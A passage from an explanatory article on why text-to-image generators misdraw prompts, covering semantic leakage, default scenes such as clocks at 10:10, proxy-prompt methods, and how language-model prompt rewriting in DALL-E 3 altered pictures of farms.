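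That conclusion goes further than the experiment supports. The experiment blocked connections between words inside the image model, after T5 had processed the prompt. If T5 has already given "pool" the meaning it has in "pool table", separating the two words afterwards can't undo that. The result is therefore consistent with the evidence that the encoder changes words' meanings.

The regions themselves are better evidence that the image model plays a role. Ventura and colleagues give examples where the regions for two animals are clearly separate at the first step but begin to merge by the middle of the process. The text embeddings entering the image model are the same at every step, so something in the image model must be bringing the regions together, even if the encoder made the two animals easier to confuse.

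The results for RAG-Diffusion also suggest two different problems. The method cut leakage by about half in Kaplan and colleagues' study but made most of the pictures worse in Ventura and colleagues' study. A zebra and a bus station are easy to separate, and using a separate description for each box may also help, but two hugging animals don't fit neatly into boxes. So part of the difference in results may come from how the objects are arranged rather than from where the error starts.

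A fix that works doesn't always show what caused the error. On SANA, adding descriptions to the prompt improved 64% of the pictures, the same share as DeLeaker, and combining the two improved 79%. More detailed text can help even when the fault is the image model's tendency to blend similar animals, and stronger attention can help the model use a weak embedding.

The two accounts can both be right. The papers share two authors, and Kaplan and colleagues say the work of Ventura and colleagues complements their own. There is strong evidence that the encoder is responsible when words change meaning in FLUX. The image model is the more likely source of blended animals, but how much the encoder contributes is still uncertain. One way to test this would be to encode "a cow and a horse", keep the "horse" token, replace the other tokens with padding and generate an image. If the horse still had a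 cow's ears, the encoder would be at least partly responsible.

The accounts also predict different results for the zebra crossing. Patching corrects the error by restoring the animal's embedding. DeLeaker would strengthen the link between the picture and an embedding that already represents a crossing, so it might only produce a clearer crossing.

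## When the expected scene overrides the request

The prompt "A butterfly is in a bee's hive" often produces a butterfly on a flower. The insect is correct, but the setting is wrong. Butterflies rarely appear in hives, so the model tends to draw the scene that training has made most likely. This isn't semantic leakage, because no other word has changed the meaning of "butterfly".

Expected scenes are useful when a prompt leaves details open. A person who asks for a duck seldom mentions water but probably won't mind a pond. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) found a less obvious default in Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Image, which drew orange cats more often for prompts about gentle cats than for prompts about hissing ones, although no prompt specified a colour. A default becomes a fault when the user asks for something else and the model draws the default anyway.

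### A worked example

Suppose a generator has only two scenes to choose from, a butterfly on a flower and a butterfly in a hive. By Bayes' rule, the probability of each scene given both words is proportional to

P(scene | "butterfly") × P("hive" | scene)

The first factor is the scene's share of all butterfly pictures. The second is the model's estimate of how often a caption for that scene would contain "hive". With invented numbers:

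| Scene | Share of butterfly pictures | Chance of "hive" in the caption | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Butterfly on a flower | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.0080 |
| Butterfly in a hive | 0.001 | 0.90 | 0.0009 |

The word "hive" favours the hive scene by 90 to 1, but the association between butterflies and flowers favours the flower scene by 800 to 1. Together, they make the flower scene about nine times as likely as the hive scene.

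A more accurate model would avoid this error, because captions for flower pictures almost never mention a hive. If the model lowered its estimate of that probability from 0.01 to 0.0001, it would favor the hive by about eleven to one. As with language models' cipher errors, a strong expectation causes mistakes only when the model's estimate of the other factor is imprecise.

Lee, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Auxiliary Prompt Blending for Target-Faithful Diffusion Generation*, connect the drift to the way diffusion models remove noise. The best single guess at the clean picture x₀ behind a noisy picture xₜ is the average of all possible clean pictures, weighted by probability:

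E[x₀ | xₜ] = Σ x₀ P(x₀ | xₜ)

If flowers have a probability of 0.9 and honeycomb 0.1, the model's prediction is an average of nine parts flowers to one part honeycomb. This averaging can't fully explain why the expected scene overrides the request, because a model with exact estimates would still produce honeycomb in about one picture in ten. The network was also trained on few examples of rare combinations, so its estimates for them are less reliable.

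### Contextual contradiction

Huberman, Patashnik and colleagues (2026), in *Image Generation from Contextually Contradictory Prompts*, call this problem contextual contradiction. Concept A contextually contradicts concept B if the model has learned in training to associate A with a third concept, C, that conflicts with B. Here A is the butterfly, B is the hive and C is the flower. A butterfly can enter a hive, so this is not a direct contradiction like a girl smiling and frowning at once, which no picture can show.

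The researchers looked for these ties in the image model's attention. In "a howling wolf", "howling" affected the wolf's mouth and also a moon that the prompt didn't mention. In "a woman writing with a dart", both "writing" and "dart" affected the area around her hand, but "writing" affected it more, and the woman held a pen. These are single examples, and the attention depends partly on the text embeddings, so they don't show which component created the ties.

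### Proxy prompts

Huberman and colleagues' remedy relies on the order in which a generator forms a picture. Given the prompt "a howling wolf and a flying bat at midday", the generator produces a night sky and a moon in the first steps, and later steps can't remove them. If it starts with a prompt for a dog and a bird and then switches to the full prompt, the scene stays in daylight and the animals become a wolf and a bat.

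The method, called Stage-Aware Prompting (SAP), uses this rough schedule for a 50-step process:

| Steps | What takes shape |
|---|---|
| 0–2 | Layout and main colours |
| 3–6 | Shape, size, pose and position of objects |
| 7–10 | Identity and material of objects |
| 11 onwards | Fine details |

It works as follows:

1. A language model, GPT-4o, receives the user's prompt, the schedule and 20 worked examples.
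2. It explains in a sentence which parts of the prompt conflict.
3. It writes a sequence of up to three prompts and chooses the steps at which to switch between them. The early ones, called proxy prompts, replace a conflicting item with something of similar shape and size that fits the scene.
4. The image model starts from noise with the first prompt and changes prompts at the chosen steps, while continuing to work on the same picture.

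For "A lion is doing a handstand", GPT-4o sets the scene in a park and has a man do the handstand for the first four steps. The man wears a lion costume in steps 5 and 6, and the prompt describes a real lion from step 7 to the end.

People often do handstands, so the first prompt produces the right pose, which is already in the picture by the time the lion appears. For a dragon blowing water, the first prompt specifies white smoke, which looks similar to mist and doesn't bring in fire.

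The substitute has to suit the layout. When a rat replaced the bat in the midday scene, nothing in the early picture was flying, and the result was a sitting wolf with bat wings. Leaving an object out until later can make it too small, because the rest of the scene already fills the space.

### How well proxy prompts work

The researchers tested SAP on three sets of prompts. Whoops! has 500 descriptions of scenes that defy common sense, and Whoops-Hard has 100 of the most difficult. ContraBench has 40 new prompts that ChatGPT suggested and people filtered. GPT-4o rated how well each picture matched its prompt from 1 to 5, and the researchers multiplied the ratings by 20, so the lowest possible score is 20.

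| Method | Whoops! | Whoops-Hard | ContraBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 78.85 | 44.30 | 57.16 |
| FLUX.1-dev with SAP | 85.10 | 62.13 | 66.16 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 82.63 | 55.73 | 57.50 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 with R2F | 83.50 | 57.06 | 59.16 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 with SAP | 85.87 | 64.40 | 65.33 |

SAP beat the other methods in the comparison, including R2F, an earlier method that alternates between a rare description and a more common one. But hard prompts were still difficult. On Whoops-Hard, SAP raised FLUX's average rating from about 2.2 to 3.1 out of 5, where 3 means the main subjects are there but an important attribute or action is missing or wrong.

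GPT-4o both wrote the proxy prompts and rated the pictures, which could have favoured SAP. But 61 people who made a total of 1,464 comparisons also preferred SAP. They judged that its picture matched the prompt better than FLUX's in 81% of cases and better than Stable Diffusion 3's in 70%.

Most of the benefit depended on good instructions. Without the worked examples, the Whoops-Hard score fell to 48.0, and without the explanation of the conflict it fell to 46.46. Changing the timing of the switches by up to one step barely affected the score. On simple prompts without a contradiction, FLUX scored 93.06 with SAP and 93.46 without it.

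The supplement to *Image Generation from Contextually Contradictory Prompts* attributes 63.3% of the remaining failures to an unsuitable proxy and 33.3% to limits of the image model. Given a prompt for a man jumping into an empty swimming pool, the image model had difficulty drawing the pool without water, even with suitable proxies.

SAP's success doesn't show whether the encoder or the image model causes the failure. The final prompt still describes a lion doing a handstand, but by then the encoder only needs to convey "lion", because the handstand is already in the image.

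Other methods also start from an ordinary scene. *Replace in Translation* (2025) has a language model plan replacements one at a time, from a man riding a horse on grassland to a human astronaut riding one on the moon, and then to a cat astronaut. Lee and colleagues blend the estimates for the requested scene and a common one at every step:

estimate = (1 − γ) × estimate for the request + γ × estimate for the common scene

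The program recalculates γ each time instead of following a fixed schedule. On RareBench, which tests unusual concepts such as a hairy frog, this raised Stable Diffusion 3's score from 61.5 to 84.1, compared with 75.7 for R2F. R2F helped far less on Whoops-Hard, which suggests that failures to give an object a rare property are easier to fix than failures to depict an unlikely scene.

### Changing the laws of nature

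In *Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?*, Lei, Pu and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of systems on 1,092 scenarios, each with three prompts. The first follows the ordinary laws of nature, the second changes a law and describes the visible result, and the third gives only the changed law. For example, the three prompts might ask for ice in a glass of water, then ice that is denser than water and lies at the bottom, and finally ice that is denser than water.

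Every model scored lower when the laws changed. SANA 1.5, for example, scored 0.82, 0.35 and 0.23 out of 1 on the three kinds of prompt. Closed systems such as Nano Banana Pro did better than open ones. The drop from the first kind of prompt to the second is relevant here because the second says what the picture should show, while the third also requires reasoning.

Scores improved when the researchers replaced common nouns with equivalent descriptions, apparently because a description evokes an object's usual appearance less strongly than a familiar noun does.

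### A full glass of wine

Photographs usually show wine glasses partly full, and for years image generators drew them that way even when users asked for a glass filled to the brim. ChatGPT improved with GPT-4o's image generation, which OpenAI released on 25 March 2025 (*Introducing 4o Image Generation*). Windows Central reported that a Reddit user had found the new tool could fill the glass.

In July 2025, Rapidata's *Fine-Tuning Stable Diffusion to Generate Full Wine Glasses* found that GPT-4o generated glasses that were almost full and sometimes full to the brim, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flux still failed to generate full ones. Changing the wording from "completely full" to "filled to the brim" made no difference.

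Rapidata, which sells human feedback, then trained Stable Diffusion on people's choices between pairs of the model's own pictures. The glasses became fuller, although the training needed no photographs of full glasses. In a run with a different training method, the glasses were full but the liquid looked more like beer, which people do photograph in full glasses.

Failure to draw a full glass is therefore no longer a general problem with image generators. The evidence on other companies' systems is too old and informal to show which of them still have it.

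### Clocks

Watch advertisements have shown ten past ten for decades, and image generators have learned to default to that time. Soon after Ideogram 2.0 was released in 2024, Analytics India Magazine asked DALL·E 3, FLUX.1 Pro and Ideogram to show 6:30, and all three failed.

Cazzaniga (2026) tested this case in *It's Always 10:10*. On 7 October 2026, he generated pictures of three clocks with 52 models. With no time in the prompt, all three clocks showed 10:10 in 67% of the pictures. He then prompted 20 current models for 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20 in three ways: with digits, with a description of where each hand should point, and with that description plus a simple drawing of the dials. Two AI models that weren't given the requested times read the clocks, and their readings agreed on 96% of the dials.

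The first column of figures below gives the share of clocks at 10:10 when the prompt specified no time. The other columns give the share of pictures in which all three clocks were right.

| Model | No time: clocks at 10:10 | Digits | Description | Description and drawing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst | 4 of 27 | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Seedream 5 Pro | 24 of 27 | 9 of 9 | 6 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
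| Nano Banana 2.1 | 22 of 27 | 7 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 24 of 27 | 0 of 9 | 1 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| MAI Image 2.5 | 27 of 27 | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Flux.2 Max | 27 of 27 | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 | 3 of 9 |
| All current models | 74% | 34% | 30% | 75% |

The best systems have solved this task, at least for these three times, while many others still fail. Seedream 5 Pro shows that a strong default needn't prevent a correct answer. It drew 10:10 in most cases when the prompt left the time open but followed every request in digits. (The test predates ChatGPT Images 2.6.)

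In an earlier trial, six pictures had the requested time written on the dial, for example in the date window, while the hands stayed at 10:10. The systems had copied the digits into the picture but hadn't converted them into hand positions.

### Riding astronauts and tiny elephants

To draw "a horse riding an astronaut", a model has to recognize that the horse is the rider and produce an unlikely scene, since photographs often show people riding horses but not the reverse. *Spectral Evolution Search* (2026) includes this prompt among its examples, but the example uses Stable Diffusion 1.5, so it is weak evidence about current systems.

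*Evaluating Semantic Variation in Text-to-Image Synthesis* (2024) provides the closest count. In about 30 attempts at each prompt, SDXL never drew a mouse chasing a cat correctly, and it drew a cat chasing a mouse correctly only twice. Since it did almost as badly on the ordinary scene, expectation can't be the main cause. After further training on equal numbers of both scenes, it drew 10 and 14 correctly. Current systems are probably better at such prompts because they have improved at binding and position, but that doesn't establish how they do on the horse and the astronaut.

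The evidence on unusual sizes is similarly limited. ContraBench includes prompts for a cruise ship in a bathtub and a monkey juggling tiny elephants, and FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3 had trouble with the elephants. An object's size is determined before its identity during generation, so a toy boat might be a suitable proxy for the cruise ship. Both models date from 2024, so their failures shouldn't count as evidence about systems from late 2026.

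An ant standing beside an elephant at true scale is almost invisible. A picture that shows both clearly has to enlarge the ant or put it close to the camera, so an ant of the wrong size may be the result of an unclear request.

### Marcus's bicycles

In *ChatGPT's “powerful new image engine”* (April 2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that good pictures can hide a lack of functional understanding. A ChatGPT user had sent him a labelled diagram of a bicycle as proof that his earlier criticisms no longer applied. Marcus found a brake labelled as part of the frame, a large gear labelled as the rear brake, and a spoke label pointing to empty space.

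Labelled bicycles are common online, so he also asked for a rarer kind, a tall tandem with a rack and panniers. In the resulting image, the rear derailleur (the part that moves the chain between gears) was in the back wheel, a rear handlebar was shaped like a saddle, and the rear brake was part of the rack. He concluded that the system was repeating familiar images without representing what the parts do.

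One reply is that these errors concern knowledge of the world, not language. The prompt never says where a derailleur goes, so a system could interpret every word correctly and still put the derailleur in the wrong place. Marcus concedes that the average person couldn't complete the task either, and few would say that they don't understand English.

The reply leaves his argument about how bicycles work intact, but it limits what the pictures show about the language component. One could test this by asking the same system in text where the derailleur belongs. A correct answer would suggest that the system has the knowledge but doesn't use it when it draws. Two pictures also can't show how often such errors occur, and OpenAI has released newer image models since.

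### Whether the bias comes from autocomplete

The drift towards expected scenes resembles autocomplete because image generators and language models both learn from examples which results are likely in a given context. But the drift doesn't require next-token prediction. FLUX has the bias even though it removes noise from a whole picture at once, while GPT-4o, which OpenAI describes as autoregressive, did better with the wine glass.

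The tendency to draw clocks at 10:10 probably comes from training photographs. Most of the clocks show 10:10 even when the prompt doesn't mention a time, so the encoder losing a requested time can't explain these cases. Cazzaniga considers this source plausible but didn't test it.

Language may still be part of the reason models fail to override the habit. Güzelant, Sunagad and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding*, found that Stable Diffusion 2.1, SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1 drew both clock hands within 6° of the requested time in fewer than 1% of pictures. They also found that training Stable Diffusion 2.1 further on clocks showing many different times was not enough to fix this, as its accuracy stayed below 1% when the time was given in words.

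The researchers then gave the model each hand's angle θ as two numbers, sin θ and cos θ, which a small network turned into tokens for the unchanged text encoder. For example, at 2:35 the hour hand is 77.5° from the top and the minute hand is 210° from it. Accuracy rose to between 63% and 78%, depending on which automatic reader checked the clocks.

This suggests ordinary text gave the image model the time in a form it couldn't easily use. But the researchers also trained the model to link each new token to the right part of the picture, and without that step accuracy was only about 10%, so the language component is at most part of the cause.

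The same four models also failed to draw requested fractions of round objects such as pizzas. The amount they drew barely correlated with the amount requested, and they often drew a whole pizza or an ordinary slice. The adapted model, given angles as input, came within 0.10 of the requested fraction in 89.5% of cases, compared with about 20% for the original models.

The source is harder to identify for the butterfly, because butterflies appear with flowers in both text and photographs. Patching a separate encoding of "a bee's hive" into the full prompt would help show whether the encoder is partly responsible.

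## When a language model rewrites the prompt

The prompt "a pool by a table" doesn't specify whether the pool is indoors, what the table is made of or what time of day it is. In the examples so far, the image model has mostly filled in such details. In systems that rewrite prompts, a language model adds many of these details first, and the image model receives only the longer description.

### Why developers add the step

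Betker, Goh and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions*, trace the need for rewriting to the way OpenAI trained DALL-E 3. Captions from the internet usually name a picture's main subject but omit the background, the number and position of objects, and obvious details such as colour. Some don't describe the picture at all, such as an advertising line for a plumbing retailer that accompanied a photograph of a bathtub.

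The team therefore built a captioner, a language model that writes descriptions of pictures. It predicts the next token as other language models do, but each prediction also depends on CLIP's embedding of the picture, F(i). Training maximises

Σ log P(tⱼ | earlier tokens, F(i))

where tⱼ is token number j of the caption. The researchers trained one version further to write short captions about the main subject, and another to describe the surroundings, style, colours and any visible text as well. For the bathtub, the short caption mentioned only the tub and a wooden floor. The long one added three pendant lights, a large window and a potted plant.

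They then trained three image generators on the same pictures for 500,000 steps, using the same T5 encoder and U-Net design. They trained one on the original captions only. For the other two, 95% of the captions came from the captioner, which wrote short captions for one and long captions for the other. Each generator produced 50,000 pictures, and the researchers used CLIP to score how similar each picture was to its caption.

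Both generators trained on synthetic captions scored slightly higher than the first when the test used human captions. *OpenAI researchers improved text to image prompt following with generated captions* reports scores of 27.1 against 26.8. The gap was much wider when the test used long captions, but the captioner had written those, which probably favoured generators trained on its style. CLIP is also poor at telling which property belongs to which object, so these scores are weak evidence about binding.

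A higher share of synthetic captions gave better results, and OpenAI trained DALL-E 3 on 95% synthetic captions and 5% original ones. But image models work best with text that resembles their training captions, and few users write prompts as long as the synthetic captions. OpenAI therefore had GPT-4 expand each short prompt into a long description, a step Betker and colleagues call "upsampling".

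They tested this on DrawBench. GPT-V, a version of GPT-4 that reads images, judged whether each picture matched the original prompt, even when the generator had received the longer one.

| System | Original prompts | Rewritten prompts |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 | 70.4% | 81.0% |
| DALL-E 2 | 49.0% | 52.4% |
| SDXL | 46.9% | 51.1% |

DALL-E 3 gained 10.6 points and the other two systems about 4. That fits the explanation about training captions, although the systems differ in many other ways. The researchers also instructed GPT-V to ignore any object that the original prompt didn't mention, so the test didn't penalize rewriting for adding objects the user hadn't asked for.

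A language model can fix problems in a prompt before the text encoder reads it. One DrawBench prompt begins "A smafml vessef epropoeilled on watvewr", and GPT-4 rewrote it as a description of a small vessel on a calm lake. Without the rewrite, the encoder would have had to work from fragments of misspelled words. Expanding a prompt can also clarify which sense of a word the user means, as in the earlier tests with homonyms.

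Rewriting the prompt doesn't fix everything. DALL-E 3 often failed to draw a horse riding an astronaut, even from a detailed prompt, and it remained unreliable with phrases such as "to the left of". Betker and colleagues blame the position errors on the model that captioned the training images, which was unreliable at stating where objects were. The captioner also invented species names for plants and birds, and DALL-E 3 was unreliable at drawing particular species. If Betker and colleagues are right, a language model can pass on its weaknesses through the training captions as well as through the encoder. Retraining the image model on captions from a better captioner would test this.

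### Filling in what the user left out

Betker and colleagues published instructions that require GPT-4 to turn short prompts into "extremely detailed and descriptive" ones of 15 to 80 words. One worked example expands "a man holding a sword" into a description of a pale figure with long white hair in a dark forest, where blue light from the blade falls on the trees.

Like autocomplete, the rewriter tends to add details that are likely given the prompt and its instructions. If p is the user's prompt, x a kind of picture and r a possible rewritten prompt, then

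P(x | p) = Σ P(r | p) × P(x | r)

where the sum runs over all the possible rewritten prompts.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rewriter given the prompt "a pool by a table" describes a pool in a garden 98% of the time. The image model draws a garden in 99% of pictures when the description mentions one and in 40% when it doesn't. The overall chance of a garden is 0.98 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.40, or about 98%. If the 40% were zero, the overall chance would still be about 97%, so the image model's own tendency to draw a garden has almost no effect on the result.

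A rewriter may treat a detail as likely because it is common in writing about the subject, or because it suits the instructions, which said that users wanted "amazing images", even if the detail is uncommon in the world. The rewriter could therefore describe an unusual kind of farm as typical even if the same language model would answer a factual question about farms correctly.

### Dairy farms and pig farms

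Sheng, Tuyttens and von Keyserlingk tested this with DALL-E 3 in *The erasure of intensive livestock farming in text-to-image generative AI* (2025). Most dairy cows and pigs in rich countries live indoors, so the researchers could compare the pictures with housing statistics.

They used three wordings for each type of farm. The first was simply "A dairy farm" or "A pig farm", the second asked for a "typical" farm, and the third asked for an image that "accurately represents the reality of what most dairy farms look like", or the same for pig farms. Each wording had one version without a location and three that named a country. They ran every version both with normal rewriting and with an added sentence from OpenAI's developer documentation that is meant to prevent rewriting and ends "DO NOT add any detail, just use it AS-IS". That makes 2 × 3 × 4 × 2 = 48 prompts, and they generated 100 pictures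 from each, for a total of 4,800.

GPT-4o sorted the pictures into outdoor scenes, indoor scenes and others, such as those with unclear backgrounds. The first author checked every picture and corrected 4.8% of the labels. The analysis left out the "other" group, which was 8.4% of the total.

These are the results for prompts that didn't name a country:

| Prompt | Normal rewriting | With the instruction not to rewrite |
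|---|---|---|
| Dairy farm, plain | 100% outdoors | 60% indoors |
| Dairy farm, "typical" | 100% outdoors | 56% indoors |
| Dairy farm, "reality" | 94% outdoors | 77% outdoors |
| Pig farm, plain | 99% outdoors | 96% indoors |
| Pig farm, "typical" | 99% outdoors | 82% indoors |
| Pig farm, "reality" | 91% outdoors | 81% outdoors |

The instruction prevented rewriting in at least 99% of cases for the plain and "typical" prompts. The image model then drew cows feeding through metal barriers and pigs on concrete floors, so it could draw indoor farms. The rewriter had replaced them with green fields and pigs wallowing in mud. Since the image model stayed the same, this weakness is inherited from the rewriter rather than the text encoder.

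GPT-4 still rewrote the "reality" prompts despite the instruction, although more simply, and most of the pictures still showed animals outdoors. It is therefore unknown what the image model would have drawn from the user's own words when the user asked most directly for the truth. visst's *Guest speaker Sky Sheng* reproduces one of these rewritten prompts. It describes a "typical dairy farm landscape" with Holstein cows on lush grass and a traditional red barn, and the quoted passage no longer mentions reality or what most farms look like.

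### Farms in different countries

When the researchers prevented rewriting, pasture appeared in only 4% of pictures for the plain prompt about American dairy farms. With normal rewriting, it appeared in 90% to 100% of dairy pictures for every country and wording, so the figure for the plain American prompt fell from at least 90% to 4%. News coverage has mentioned the 4% alongside the 94% in the table, but those figures come from different prompts and aren't a before-and-after comparison.

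The next table gives the share of dairy pictures with pasture when the researchers prevented rewriting.

| Country | Plain prompt | "Typical" prompt | Actual access to pasture |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4% | 10% | Under 3% of lactating cows |
| Germany | 6% | 15% | No current figure |
| New Zealand | 29% | 57% | 99% |

The image model put the United States and New Zealand in the right order but drew far too little pasture for New Zealand. Rewritten prompts gave more accurate pictures of New Zealand, but only because the rewriter added pasture everywhere, which offset the image model's error. For pig farms, the prompts without rewriting produced indoor scenes in 95% of American pictures, 84% of Spanish ones and 76% of Australian ones, compared with real figures of about 98%, 95% and 90%.

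### Why the rewriter preferred pasture

Sheng and colleagues can't say why the rewriter produced these scenes, because OpenAI hasn't published its full rules for rewriting. They suggest that its developers may have considered routine farming practices too disturbing for the public. They also call the result disinformation, which they define as deliberately spreading false information. Their experiment doesn't show that anything was deliberate, because it measured only the pictures. A simpler explanation is that writing about farms mentions meadows more often than feed barriers, and that asking for attractive detail strengthens this tendency.

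OpenAI's tests might not have revealed the problem. Sheng and colleagues examined 8,000 captions from a collection that OpenAI used to evaluate DALL-E 3 and found 93 about cows or cattle. Of these, 58 described pastoral scenes and six described a few cows in indoor pens. A system that always put cows on grass would have done well on most of the 93.

The study has other limits. "Indoors" and "outdoors" are broad categories. Some outdoor pictures showed crowded animals, and some indoor ones showed animals moving freely. Even the indoor animals were clean and healthy, and the pigs had curly tails, which farms usually remove. The researchers considered only Western countries. They also generated 480 pictures with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, but most were close-ups of one to three animals, which show little of the farm.

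The main results apply to DALL-E 3 through OpenAI's developer access. OpenAI made GPT-4o's image generation the default in ChatGPT in April 2025, and according to IBTimes UK, it is unclear whether today's ChatGPT draws farms the same way. Newer systems still draw idealised scenes by default. Mint's *AI makes rewilding look tame* describes a study in which two geographers at the University of Aberdeen asked Gemini, ChatGPT and other chatbots for pictures of rewilded British landscapes. Nearly all had distant hills, a tidy meadow and golden light, and none had wolves or dead animals. Gemini could draw a messier landscape, but only when given detailed instructions. The pictures alone can't show whether a rewriter or the image model added the golden light.

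### Hidden words in DALL-E 2

Users had found hidden additions to prompts before DALL-E 3 existed. In July 2022, OpenAI announced that DALL-E 2 would generate images of people that better reflected the diversity of the world's population. *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* explained only that a new technique applied when a prompt described a person without specifying race or gender, as in "firefighter". In OpenAI's internal evaluation, users were 12 times as likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds when the technique was used.

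The same day, the writer and programmer Andy Baio gave DALL-E 2 an unfinished prompt, "a sign that spells". *A Sign That Spells* (Offert and Phan, 2022) recounts that it returned images of people holding signs with words such as "woman", "black" and "Asian". New Scientist's *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female' to some image prompts* (2022) reported similar results from Richard Zhang of Adobe Research. His prompt "a person holding a sign that says" produced an image of a Black woman holding a sign that read "BLACK".

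The trick worked because the user's words changed the meaning of the hidden word. "Black" describes a person when it follows "a firefighter", but after "a sign that says" it becomes the text on the sign and is visible in the picture. In Zhang's example it apparently did both, like the words with two roles that Rassin and colleagues found in the same system.

OpenAI then confirmed to New Scientist that it changed "underspecified" prompts by adding a race and gender, with weights based on the world's population. It seems to have done this by attaching keywords at random. GPT-4's later rewriting is more fluent, so an unfinished sentence may not expose it as easily.

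### Variety, fairness and the user's request

Developers have a reasonable case for adding such details. If most doctors in the training pictures are men, a request for a doctor will usually produce a man, so an unchanged prompt doesn't give a neutral result. Sheng and colleagues, citing OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), report that the company used rewriting in DALL-E 3 to vary people's skin tones, remove brands and public figures, and add detail. OpenAI acknowledged that rewriting could introduce new biases.

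Critics of the 2022 method objected that it left the model unchanged. Offert and Phan wrote that OpenAI "did not fix the model but the user". Sandra Wachter of the University of Oxford called the method "a sticking plaster" in New Scientist's report. The critics describe the mechanism accurately, but changing the prompt can still change what people see. Their objection is stronger when the added words don't suit the request.

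*ChatGPT image bias* (Popular AI, 2026) describes instructions for GPT-4 that Derek Leben obtained in December 2023. They gave different ancestries "EQUAL probability" in pictures of people, but this rule had disappeared a month later. Equal shares differ from the world-population weights of 2022, and neither matches the population of any particular country or period. A developer who asked DALL-E 3 for a picture of a child named Kate making pizza with friends received a rewritten prompt that assigned the children five ethnic identities.

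Google had a similar failure in February 2024. It had tuned Gemini to show a range of people in its pictures, but Gemini did so even in contexts where that was wrong. Google paused Gemini's pictures of people and called the results "embarrassing and wrong". It attributed the problem to tuning, so this isn't necessarily a case of prompt rewriting.

According to Popular AI, OpenAI acknowledges in its 2025 documentation for GPT-4o image generation that the system's demographic choices may not fit a particular culture or place, and says the system should follow users' explicit preferences. The rule seems sensible, but it only helps users who notice the missing detail before they ask. It wouldn't have helped with the farms, where the users did ask for reality.

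### When the user has a picture in mind

The farm study measured accuracy about the world. *As Generative Models Improve, People Adapt Their Prompts*, by Jahani, Manning and colleagues, measured whether people could get a picture they already had in mind, which is closer to everyday use. They showed each participant a target picture and gave them ten attempts to reproduce it with written prompts.

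The researchers randomly assigned people to use DALL-E 2, DALL-E 3 with their prompts unchanged, or DALL-E 3 with their prompts rewritten by GPT-4. To prevent rewriting in the second group, they began each prompt with a hidden instruction not to change it. Participants didn't know which version they had or that anything might alter their prompts. The first report covers 1,891 people and more than 18,000 prompts. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (2024), another version of the paper, reports 2,059 people and dates the experiment to December 2023.

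According to Popular AI, people using DALL-E 3 with their own prompts did better than people using DALL-E 2, but rewriting the prompts removed 58% of that advantage. A 10-point lead, for example, would shrink to 4.2 points.

This result is compatible with the gain on DrawBench because the two tests treat extra details differently. When scoring DrawBench images, GPT-V ignored objects that nobody had requested. In the copying task, adding a likely detail, such as a forest, makes the copy worse if the target picture doesn't contain it. Rewriting may also make it harder for people to learn from each attempt, because changing one word in the prompt can lead GPT-4 to change several other things.

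The experiment used 2023 models, but Popular AI reports that a January 2026 revision of the paper still describes rewriting as helpful for some tasks and harmful for others. In the 2025 and 2026 tests described earlier, a language model helped with figurative prompts and unlikely scenes but worsened the results for some translated words. Rewriting seems to help most when it works out something the prompt implies, and to hurt when it adds something the prompt allows but doesn't imply.

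### Earlier messages as context

In a chat, the rewriter can also use the user's earlier messages. Under the instructions published by Betker and colleagues, GPT-4 should refer to the earlier conversation and revise the whole description if the user wants a change, but ignore that conversation if the user wants a new image.

In the worked example, after the prompt about the man with the sword, the user types "make the light red". On its own, this would be a strange prompt for a picture. GPT-4 keeps the pale figure and the dark forest and changes the blade's glow from blue to red. The user's original prompt never mentioned a light, so "the light" refers to something the rewriter invented.

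The next request is for a frog playing dominoes, and GPT-4 drops the swordsman. But the new scene is also set in a forest. This may be a coincidence, since frogs are often pictured in forests, or it may be a small example of earlier context influencing a request that was meant to start afresh. Repeating the request in an empty conversation would help to show which.

The same mechanism could affect "a pool by a table". A rewriter might reasonably describe a pool table after several messages about furnishing a bar, or water and a sun lounger after a discussion of hotel gardens. Whether either is a mistake depends on whether the user meant to continue the conversation. Sheng and colleagues avoided this by sending every prompt as a separate request with no memory of the others.

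Randomly adding details that a prompt leaves out makes unrelated pictures more varied, but it can also make pictures in a series inconsistent. In July 2022, according to Popular AI, a DALL-E 2 user complained that a character's ethnicity changed between the pictures of a storyboard.

### Seeing the rewritten prompt

People who used DALL-E 3 through OpenAI's developer interface could read the rewritten prompts, which is how Sheng and colleagues recorded them. They report that OpenAI documented the rewriting for programmers but didn't tell people who used the ChatGPT website or app, and they recommend that OpenAI tell those users too. OpenAI's current image tool still returns the rewritten prompt to developers in the "revised_prompt" field described earlier.

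That field helps distinguish two errors that can look the same in the finished picture. Suppose a user asks for "a pool by a table" and gets a picture of a pool table. If the revised prompt mentions billiards, the error came from the rewriting step. If the revised prompt clearly describes a swimming pool, the error came later in the system.

### Planning before drawing

Recent systems can also plan a picture, including where objects go, before they generate it. This could help with requests where a fluent description isn't enough, such as placing eight objects in a fixed order.

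In ChatGPT Images 2.6, developers control this with the "complexity" setting. According to Mediasat, low complexity suits quick edits, and medium or high complexity suits pictures with many elements or constraints. Complexity affects how much goes into the scene, and a separate quality setting controls fine detail. OpenAI recommends low complexity for most edits, at whatever quality the project needs.

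This advice is consistent with the results on rewriting. A person editing a picture usually wants one thing to change and everything else to stay the same, so additions are unwelcome. But the advice is the developer's recommendation, not a measurement. A fair test would run the same prompts at each complexity level, hold the quality setting constant, and count both unrequested additions and missed requirements. Planning could also affect the picture without appearing in the revised prompt. Someone reading that prompt would then see only part of what the system had added.

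## Predicting and controlling what a prompt will produce

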